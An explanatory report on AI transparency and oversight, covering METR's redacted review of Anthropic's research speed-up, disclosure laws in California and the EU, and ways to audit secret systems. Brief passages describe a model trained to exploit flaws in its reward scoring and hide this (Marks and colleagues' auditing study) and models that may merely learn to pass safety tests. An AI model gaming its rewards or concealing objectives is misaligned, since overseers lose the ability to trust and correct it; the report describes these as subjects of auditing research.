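| Employees' average view of how much AI speeds up their own work | About 12 times |

The last figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It could be roughly right without contradicting the others. Suppose staff work for 50 days of a 100-day project and spend the other 50 waiting for a training run. If AI makes the staff 12 times faster, their work takes about 4 days and the whole project takes about 54, so the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

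Estimates based on how much code a company writes have a similar problem. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's reported code output to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's researchers, but noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. More code means faster research only if the extra code is useful and the rest of the work speeds up too.

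It is also hard to say how much of a speed-up is due to AI. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's employees also disagreed about AI's share.

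Suppose progress has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without the additional help from AI, the rate would be 1.2, so that help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. But researchers were already using AI before October 2025. If it made them 1.2 times as fast then, the current rate without any AI would be 1.0, and AI's full effect would be a factor of 2. The same records can therefore show that AI makes progress less than twice as fast compared with earlier AI use, or twice as fast compared with no AI.

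News reports can easily omit these distinctions. AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had compared the recent pace with the average over about nineteen months, and only on well-specified tasks. It was uncertain how well those tasks reflect broader real-world ability.

Measuring AI capability and research speed involves the same kind of conceptual novelty that made the invented lender's steadiness score hard to judge. Researchers have no standard unit for AI capability and no agreed definition of research speed, so an outsider with all of Anthropic's records would still have to choose a unit and a definition.

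### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models. In its August 2026 report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors, along with the news that Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into the company's products and internal systems.

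METR could also read a private version of the report, which was less certain. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

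METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration by describing it as "less than two", when "roughly two" would have been more informative.

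The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the company's doubt about whether the speed-up was above or below 2. Readers who saw only the public version would have thought the matter more settled than Anthropic did. JPMorgan's investors were in a similar position in April 2012, when the bank published a risk figure from a new model without mentioning that it had changed models.

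In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the February report also relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

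### Judging a redacted report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

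The reviewers listed what they had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published version also gives no speed-up for individual stages of training.

A reader can still check a good deal of METR's reasoning about the index. The assessment shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions and lists reasons why the true acceleration might be higher or lower than 2. But METR's overall judgement also relied on material it could not publish. METR wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot tell whether they would have weighed it the same way.

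Unreleased models show how much the missing information can matter. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in capability and no lasting change in the pace. The scores of internal models make that reading hard to defend. METR was able to use those scores in its public estimate, but otherwise outsiders could not have known that they were missing the strongest evidence of acceleration.

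On Mowshowitz's reading, METR saw no bottleneck that would keep AI progress from accelerating further. That is arguably the most important conclusion for a government, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A specialist who expects a shortage of computing power or good ideas to slow progress therefore can't tell whether METR considered that argument and rejected it for a good reason.

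Readers have grounds for trusting METR. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. Mowshowitz adds that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they merely confirmed what they already believed. However, METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

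Anthropic's broad agreement with METR's conclusions is weak confirmation of them. Both organisations interpreted the same records, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling since September for the industry to slow down because of the accelerating pace. An independent check would need a second team with the same access.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had set a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for evaluators to issue verdicts that others must take on trust. There is no settled way to measure the risk, and a model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to do well on that test. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and recognise an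 evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly to developers.

Cotra offered an earlier METR investigation as an example, and thought a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as she could. The November assessment fell well below that standard because of its redactions. Cotra had accepted that protecting intellectual property would sometimes make full openness impossible.

Some of METR's reviews have lost less to redaction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) records that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so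 there was less to remove. Deeper access can make a review better informed but harder for readers to check.

### Could publication help rivals?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company's answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. For the November assessment, it said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

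AI developers have a stronger argument for secrecy than most companies do. If Anthropic published a method for training models faster, other developers could adopt it, and the whole industry might reach dangerous capabilities sooner. People who fear rapid AI progress therefore also have a reason to want such a method kept secret. By contrast, if Cybergenetics had to publish the code of TrueAllele, its DNA software, rivals might sell a better product, which would hurt Cybergenetics but hardly anyone else.

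Even a number can be useful to a competitor. Competitors who saw an estimate of how much a company had gained from better algorithms, for instance, would have some idea of how much they could gain by looking for similar improvements.

But Anthropic would want to keep these details from competitors even if publishing them posed no danger to the public, so its decision to redact something is weak evidence of danger. The argument is also stronger for some items than for others. Rivals could use a description of a training technique to go faster, but they would gain less from an estimate of how long the current pace can continue, which may be just what a legislator needs. Because Anthropic made the decisions itself and the public cannot see the material, nobody outside can judge whether it redacted the right things. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

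Cotra points out that AI companies learn how to monitor and align models mainly from each other's publications, because competitors find it legally and socially hard to exchange detailed information in private. But evidence detailed enough for another company to copy a safety practice may also reveal how the models were built.

### A request from Parliament

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. She wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

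Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is harder to refuse, because White's letter explained why rivals should not see the material, and the committee is not a rival. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, since each reader adds risk. It could also doubt that members of Parliament would learn much from estimates of algorithmic progress without specialist advisers. Both problems seem manageable. Courts in New Jersey and Austria have faced the same worries about source code and credit scores, and could order confidential review.

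Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but he also praised the company for allowing the assessment and preferred a redacted report to none.

### California's safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

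SB 53 lets developers redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. METR's list of missing evidence served much the same purpose as such a description, although its assessment was voluntary.

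Readers can learn from a description of a redaction where information is missing, but not whether the redaction was necessary, and SB 53 does not require an independent person to review each one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the five-year retention rule would at least preserve the evidence, but the attorney general would first need some reason to suspect that a company had hidden too much.

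SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The act does not define research speed or specify how to measure it, so two developers' reports on acceleration might not be comparable.

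### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Another California law, AB 2013, concerns the data from which generative AI systems learn. Since January 2026, developers that offer such systems to Californians have had to post a high-level summary of their training data online. The summary must cover, among other things:

- the sources or owners of the datasets and roughly how many data points they contain
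- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- how the developer cleaned or modified it, and when it was collected

Unlike SB 53, this law has no general exception for trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general over the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that its choice of datasets and its methods for cleaning them were valuable because competitors did not know them. xAI said that forcing it to publish them would destroy that value, and so take its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. It also argued that the law was too vague and violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

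The property argument has some support in earlier law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data for pesticides, the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But it held that a company could not reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose it. xAI can reply that AB 2013 covers systems released as far back as 2022, before California passed the law, though California can argue that a high-level summary need not reveal any secret.

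The strength of xAI's claim depends on how much detail "high-level" requires. Rivals would learn almost nothing from a statement that a company trained its model on public web pages and licensed books, but they could learn a lot from an exact list of sources with the size of each. The vagueness xAI complains of therefore also lets a developer protect itself by writing a general summary, though the public then learns less.

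American courts are more tolerant of compelled speech when the law requires businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. Whether a dataset includes personal information looks like such a fact. xAI's best argument is that the state should have to show what consumers would do with the information. A novelist who suspects that a model was trained on her books would have an obvious use for it, but she might not be able to tell from a general summary whether they were included.

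### What European regulators can demand

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation about a model's design, training and testing, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

The European Commission can demand documents and further information from a developer. If these are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself. It may require access through the developer's usual interface or by other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual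 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The officials and experts must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may ask only for what they strictly need. A developer therefore cannot refuse a valid request just by calling the material secret, whereas Anthropic could when Byrne asked for METR's report. Rivals don't see the material, so the argument that disclosure would accelerate them is much weaker.

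However, the act generally does not apply to research and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The extent of the Commission's powers is less clear for models that only the developer's staff use than for released ones. METR found much of its evidence of acceleration in these internal models. A regulator that examines only released models might be looking at a generation that the company's researchers no longer use.

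The public also gains little directly. It learns whether the Commission acted, but may not learn what the documents contained. Outside scientists would have to trust the Commission's judgement, as they now have to trust METR's.

### Disclosure is falling

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, gives developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do, and how people use it. The researchers count information that a company has published or supplied for publication, and they award the point whether or not the company's practices are good.

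The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI developers' disclosure out of 100, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when the index covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers revised the 100 items and added companies that had not taken part before, so the averages are not directly comparable. But even allowing for the revised items, some companies that appear in both editions had drops too large to dismiss. Meta went from 60 to 31, and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18.

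IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of what the index covers and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI could do the same, because IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and has fewer secrets that others would want to copy. Because the index measures routine disclosure, a company could also score well on it and still redact most of an outside reviewer's evidence about how fast its research is moving.

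### Who would read the documents?

Regulators need specialists to use the information they receive. METR's assessment of one main question at one cooperative company took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks. At that rate, studying four such questions a year at each of ten developers would take 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 full-time specialists working 46 weeks a year. Studying a company that resisted would take longer.

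Two dozen people is a large team for this field, though a small one for a government. A regulator must recruit people who understand how companies train frontier models, and the companies want to hire the same people. The competition can be direct, as when Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team. The Commission can appoint outside experts, which helps, but they come from the same small group, and anyone who has recently worked for a developer may not be independent of it.

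California sends its confidential summaries to an emergency agency, which has more experience with fires and earthquakes than with estimates of algorithmic progress. Unless the agency hired or borrowed specialists, it would have little basis for disputing a developer's claim that a risk was low.

Access and staff are also useful only if the reviewers have something definite to test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team repeating METR's work today might choose a different baseline or make a different assumption about the difficulty of test questions, and get a speed-up of 1.4 where METR got 1.9. Without an agreed method, neither a regulator nor the company could easily show that the second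 team's figure was wrong.

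## Proposals for checking a system without publishing it

Byrne wanted Anthropic to show METR's full report only to his committee. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several similar ways to let outsiders check other systems without letting competitors copy them. The proposals use published error counts, cryptography, auditors with special access, and employees who report what they see.

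### Errors as a reason to ask for more

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) borrow an idea from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts for someone else, the principal, who cannot see how well the agent is doing the job. For instance, a landlord who lives abroad can't easily tell whether his letting agent hired a good plumber.

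The two law professors regard companies that decide on loans, jobs or housing as agents of the public, because laws on discrimination and fair credit give these companies public duties. Such a company may spend too little on accuracy when nobody can see the difference, and then defend secrecy because it hides the poor work. In one of their examples, the crime-forecasting software PredPol, between 99.4% and 99.9% of predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. The professors blame incentives, because a police department complains when the software misses a crime but not when it predicts one that never happens.

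A bank's directors would object that they work for shareholders, and Cofone and Strandburg concede that people disagree about how far a private firm's public duties extend. But their argument mostly depends on two weaker claims, that the company knows more about its errors than outsiders do and that other people bear much of the harm. Both are true of the invented lender. It loses €80 when it turns away a good borrower, who may lose the chance to buy a car and get to work.

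They therefore want companies to start by publishing how often a system approves people in each group, along with its error profile. Suppose the lender scores 500 people in each of two groups, and 400 in each group would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 360 | 390 |
| Would repay, refused | 40 | 10 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 40 |
| Would default, refused | 90 | 60 |
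| Total errors | 50 | 50 |

The lender is wrong about 10% of the people in each group, so a regulator who saw only the overall error rate would have no reason to worry. But it refuses 10% of the good borrowers in group A and only 2.5% of those in group B. The impact ratio that New York requires for hiring software would not give the regulator reason to worry either. The lender approves 370 people in group A and 430 in group B, so the ratio is 0.86, which is above 0.8.

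Under the proposal, a marked disparity like this one creates a rebuttable presumption that the lender should disclose more. A court or regulator accepts such a presumption unless the company disproves it. The lender could answer, for example, that it has fewer past loans from group A and that collecting more data would be very expensive. If this explanation failed, the regulator could demand details of the data, then the formula.

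An imbalance between the two kinds of error can also be a reason to question a system, but it may be justified. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. Similarly, wrongly denying food aid to a hungry family probably does more harm than wrongly giving it to a family that could manage without it. A company would have to explain how the imbalance in its own system benefits anyone other than the company.

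Different repayment rates can't explain the disparity in the lender example, because both groups repay at the same rate. In real data the rates often differ, and then even a score that treats groups alike in Northpointe's sense makes unequal errors, as COMPAS did. Cofone and Strandburg call disparities highly suggestive of a problem in the design, which is too strong when part of the gap follows mathematically from the different rates. Since they use a disparity only as a reason to ask questions, a company could respond with that explanation. But regulators should expect the presumption to apply to a large share of imperfect systems, including some that were built honestly.

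### Different information for different people

Disclosure can vary by audience. The lender could publish its error profile and the sources of its data, tell each applicant which facts counted against her, and show the weights and loan records only to a regulator or an auditor. In a lawsuit, the other side's expert could see them under a protective order. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest "walled gardens", in which approved researchers may run only certain kinds of test.

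In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues had already argued for fitting explanations to their audience. They give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not seen the cyclist, so she can brake. An engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed record of everything the car's systems did. Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of cost that explanations can involve and conclude that an explanation is worth giving only if its benefits to society exceed its costs.

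That rule is sensible, but a company that weighs the two sides itself will notice how disclosure harms it and may overlook how the public benefits. The two law professors therefore would not leave the decision to the company.

Partial disclosure can also reveal too little to be useful. A company could give a high-level description of the fairness principle its hiring program applies without revealing that most of the training examples were men. Redacted code can show what happens to an application at each step, but an auditor may still need the missing weights to reproduce a result.

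### When fears of gaming and copying are sound

Companies often argue that people will game a system if they know how it works. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as making yourself look more deserving than you are. They think disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when the score is an imperfect stand-in for what the company wants to know, people can change a fact the score relies on, the change is worth the money or effort, and it improves their score without making them any more deserving.

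The invented lender's steadiness figure meets all four conditions. The rejected applicant made 40% of her calls to the same five people, and she would have got the loan at 48%. If she made 100 calls, 16 more to her mother would have been enough, but those calls would not have made her more likely to repay. Missed payments fail the fourth condition, because a person who starts paying on time is a better borrower. If an applicant gets a wrongly recorded missed payment corrected, the lender's decision also becomes more accurate.

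So a company that says its score is easy to game is admitting that the score is only loosely connected to what it is supposed to measure. The professors give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, hardly anyone will fake that to get the job. Many people would fake a single ten-hour stint, but that was a poor test of devotion to begin with.

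A company sometimes has good reason to hide the details of its system from the public, though not from an auditor. A bank's fraud alarm, for example, may depend on patterns that criminals could easily abandon if they knew about them. Similarly, if the police know that a gang uses a certain house, a visit to the house is excellent evidence of membership until the gang finds out and moves.

The fear of copying is strongest when a company has spent a lot on an accurate system and sells it in a competitive market. It is weaker when a government commissioned the software, because the contract already paid for the development. It is also weaker when a company built its model cheaply from records that it collected in its ordinary business and that competitors cannot get. Rivals can rarely reverse-engineer a scoring formula, because its results are spread among thousands of people who do not know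 each other, so the secret can last longer than is reasonable to reward the developer.

Cofone and Strandburg see almost no case for protecting an inaccurate system, since they think it is unlikely to have required much valuable investment. But Kamran and colleagues found that it is hard for any model to predict sepsis before doctors suspect it, so a developer could spend years on one that still makes many mistakes. A better reason for disclosure is that buyers often can't judge such a system even after using it, as Epic's customers showed. If hospitals pay as much for a bad alarm as for a good one, the developers of both benefit equally from secrecy.

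Companies might claim that even an error profile helps competitors. A rival who read the table above would learn that the lender turns away good borrowers in group A, and might offer them loans. That would hurt the lender, but competition is supposed to let rivals win customers this way.

### Who counts the errors?

The table depends on knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender does not know. Cofone and Strandburg reply that companies can estimate errors by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, by checking old decisions against what happened later, or by using their test data. They add that it is a warning sign if a company cannot produce an error profile for an important system, and that regulators might ban the system. Where nobody can establish the right answers, approval rates by group could still support a presumption.

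For lending, the most reliable method is to lend to a random sample of refused applicants, but this is expensive. Suppose the lender made loans to 50 of the 130 people it refused in group A, chosen at random. About 15 would repay and 35 would default. At €80 earned per repaid loan and €600 lost per default, the experiment would cost the lender about €19,800, and 50 loans would give only a rough estimate. It would also leave about 35 people with debts they couldn't pay. A regulator could reasonably demand this from a large bank, but it would be harsh to ban a small lender for not making loans it expects to lose money on.

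The company would normally calculate its own error profile, and it has a motive to make the results look good. It can choose a convenient sample or a generous definition of success. Epic reported much higher accuracy for its sepsis alarm than researchers in Michigan, who used a different definition of sepsis. The professors would require companies to follow best practice and publish their methods, which would help specialists but wouldn't guarantee that the figures are right.

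Their proposal mainly addresses trade secrecy. It also helps people without specialised knowledge a little, since anyone can see that 40 is more than 10. It does much less about conceptual novelty, because measuring error requires a right answer, and nobody has agreed on one for a quality such as "dominance". The article says that systems that write text need comparable measures of error, but for many uses these don't exist yet.

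### Proving that a secret rule was followed

An applicant can't tell, even from an accurate error profile, whether the company used the same formula on her. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six colleagues proposed that companies and governments use cryptography to prove they used the same formula, without revealing it.

The first step is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender writes its formula in a file, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short string of characters. The lender publishes the string before it makes any decisions. Nobody can work out the formula from the string, and the lender cannot later swap the formula, because no existing computer can find a second file that produces the same string.

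The random number stops outsiders from guessing the formula. The lender's formula has three weights. If an outsider assumed that each was between −5 and 5 and had one decimal place, there would be only about a million possible formulas. Without the random number, a laptop could hash them all in seconds and see which one matched the string. With a long random number in the file, there are far too many possibilities to try.

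The second step is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Their owner wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The owner then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess and would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 rounds the friend is sure that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

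The lender would prove that it knows a file which matches the published string, and that the formula in this file gives a default probability of 13.0% for this applicant's data. Software breaks the calculation into simple arithmetic steps and produces a proof that the applicant's own computer can check. The lender and the applicant do not need to interact live, because a hash function generates the unpredictable challenges, a role the friend played in the ball example by swapping the balls.

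A commitment with proofs would solve a problem in CK's case against D&B, where checking the declared formula meant showing her other customers' scores. Each customer could check her own score against the same sealed formula without seeing anyone else's data. If a lender showed one applicant a false formula that left out phone records, it could not produce a valid proof for it. If New York's DNA laboratory had committed to the version of its software that regulators approved, it could not have quietly added a function that discarded data.

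Kroll and his colleagues also dealt with decisions that involve chance, such as a visa lottery. An official could run the lottery many times in private and keep the result that favours a friend. To prevent this, the official commits to a secret random number in advance and then combines it with one that nobody controls, such as the result of a public dice roll.

A proof shows only that the company followed its declared rule, which may be a bad one. A lender could commit to refusing everyone born on a Tuesday and prove that it followed that rule in every case. The proof also doesn't show that the data is true, so it wouldn't reveal a wrongly recorded missed payment. It doesn't cover what people do with a score either. UnitedHealth could have proved that nH Predict followed its declared rule for every forecast while managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays close to the forecasts.

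A company could also prove, for example, that its sealed formula makes exactly the errors it reported on a particular set of past loans. That would stop it from inventing the figures, but someone would still have to check that the loans were a fair sample.

A proof for a formula as simple as the lender's takes almost no computing. For neural networks, the amount of computing needed has been the main obstacle, though it is falling. *zkLLM* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported a proof for language models with 13 billion internal settings in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) cut the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds. At that rate, a company could prove 25,000 decisions by a model of that size in about a week on one machine. That is practical for loans or job applications, but it would be much harder for a chatbot, because the leading models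 are far larger and run once for every word fragment they produce.

Cryptography addresses only a narrow part of trade secrecy, and it increases the need for specialised knowledge, because a judge who accepts a proof has to trust whoever wrote the software that checks it. Cryptography does not help with conceptual novelty, since a company can prove that it calculated steadiness correctly without anyone knowing what steadiness means.

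### What auditors can learn at each level of access

Someone still has to judge whether the rule is good, and an auditor with confidential access could do so. How much the auditor can find out depends on what the company lets them see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues distinguish between access to a system's answers, access to its internal workings, and access to information about how the company built and uses it.

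An auditor with the first kind of access can only send queries and record the answers. This was enough for Rhea and colleagues to discover that personality scores changed with the file format. Queries work well for finding common faults that the auditor thinks to look for, but they can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects one applicant in a thousand, an auditor who submits 500 random applications has about a 61% chance of missing it, and would need to submit about 3,000 for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Even then, the auditor has to recognise the odd answer as a mistake.

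A system may also behave differently during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did so for years, so inspectors who measured only their exhaust in the laboratory got clean results. Katyal (2019) argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that outsiders didn't notice because the software was secret.

Outsiders who want to send queries without permission also face legal risks. Four researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job and housing websites to test for discrimination. They sued the US government because they feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, for breaking the sites' terms of service. According to Katyal, a federal court held in 2018 that most of their plans fell outside the act but that creating fake accounts might be covered. The same court decided in 2020 that breaking a public website's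 terms is not a crime under the act. A company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

Access to a system's internal workings helps auditors find rare and hidden faults, because they can read instructions that hardly ever run. When a New Jersey court ordered a breathalyser maker to reveal its code, reviewers found that the maker had switched off the detection of catastrophic errors. The device could therefore run invalid instructions while appearing to work, and anyone testing it with breath samples would have seen a plausible number.

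Nobody can read a neural network in this way, but internal access seems to help there too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal this. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's internal settings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. The result is only suggestive, because it comes from one model and one failed team. It also doesn't show how much the internal settings helped, since the fourth team lacked the training data too.

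Documents can reveal things that queries and code can't, such as why the company chose a definition and which tests gave results it didn't like. An auditor who knew that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to the doctor's intervention would have known what to test first. But documents give only the company's own account, which was a weakness of ORCAA's audit of HireVue.

The three kinds of access work best together. An auditor can use documents to identify where a fault might be, the internal workings to check whether it is there, and queries on realistic cases to find out how much harm it does. If a company offers only one kind of access, its choice affects which faults the auditor is likely to miss.

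### Who pays the auditor?

Cofone and Strandburg warn that every intermediary creates a new principal-agent problem. The public can't see how hard an auditor worked, and an auditor the company hires and pays has a reason to keep the company happy. They advise paying attention to how auditors are funded, and suggest that groups representing the public should perhaps have a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent.

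The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

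The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. It also involved something that a second inspector can remeasure with the same instrument. Audits of hiring software have no such instrument, so a dishonest auditor is harder to catch and independent funding is more valuable.

Some data science auditors have arranged part of this themselves. Pymetrics paid its academic auditors through a grant before it knew their results, and METR took no money from Anthropic. In both cases, though, the company had agreed to the choice of auditor and could decline to invite the same people back, whereas the factories in Gujarat had no such choice.

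Auditors can supply specialised knowledge that a court or a customer lacks, but they often need two kinds. Someone who examines a sepsis alarm has to understand both medicine and statistics, and Cofone and Strandburg regard this need as the only truly new difficulty in choosing an intermediary. Confidential access also does little to address conceptual novelty. Two honest auditors with every file could still disagree about whether a lender should use steadiness, and nobody else could join the argument because the evidence is secret.

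### Employees who report problems

An auditor has to be told or guess where to look, but the employees who built the system may already know. Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that American trade secret law already gives these employees a little-noticed way to disclose what they know.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 made it easier for companies to sue over stolen secrets. It also gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity also covers secrets included in court filings made under seal. Companies are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements.

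Suppose a data scientist at the invented lender notices that steadiness marks down recent immigrants. Because she suspects illegal discrimination, she can take the formula and the test results to a lawyer, and the lender can't sue her for revealing its secrets. The lawyer must keep them confidential, so competitors don't learn them. She can also explain what the weight of −1.5 does, which an outsider would need time and training to work out.

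The phrase "violation of law" is broad. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so an employee who knew that an advertised accuracy figure was false could report that too. Katyal also hopes that companies will behave better if they know that any engineer could report them. She cites figures from fraud investigations, in which employees' tips first exposed nearly 40% of cases, compared with 16.5% for internal audits and 13.4% for management reviews. Fraud is a favourable comparison, however, because a forged invoice is easier to recognise as wrong than an odd statistical pattern.

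The immunity has serious gaps, many of which Katyal points out herself:

- It does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics, campaign groups or the public.
- It protects against trade secret claims but not against dismissal, and it offers no reward.
- It does not create an exception to the anti-hacking law.
- It does not clearly extend to a technical expert whom the lawyer hires to examine the code.

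Courts may also object if an employee takes too much. In a case under another whistleblower law, a judge wrote that the law did not authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of confidential documents. Yet code reveals little without the data it runs on, so an employee who takes only a few pages may be unable to prove anything. Companies can respond by letting fewer people see the whole system, which would also make internal scrutiny harder.

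The immunity's most important limit is that it applies only when the person suspects a violation of the law. If the data scientist thinks that steadiness is meaningless but legal, the immunity doesn't help her. The law is least likely to have rules for new kinds of system, so the immunity offers the least protection when a system is conceptually novel.

### Protection for AI workers in late 2026

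The same gap exists at AI companies. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

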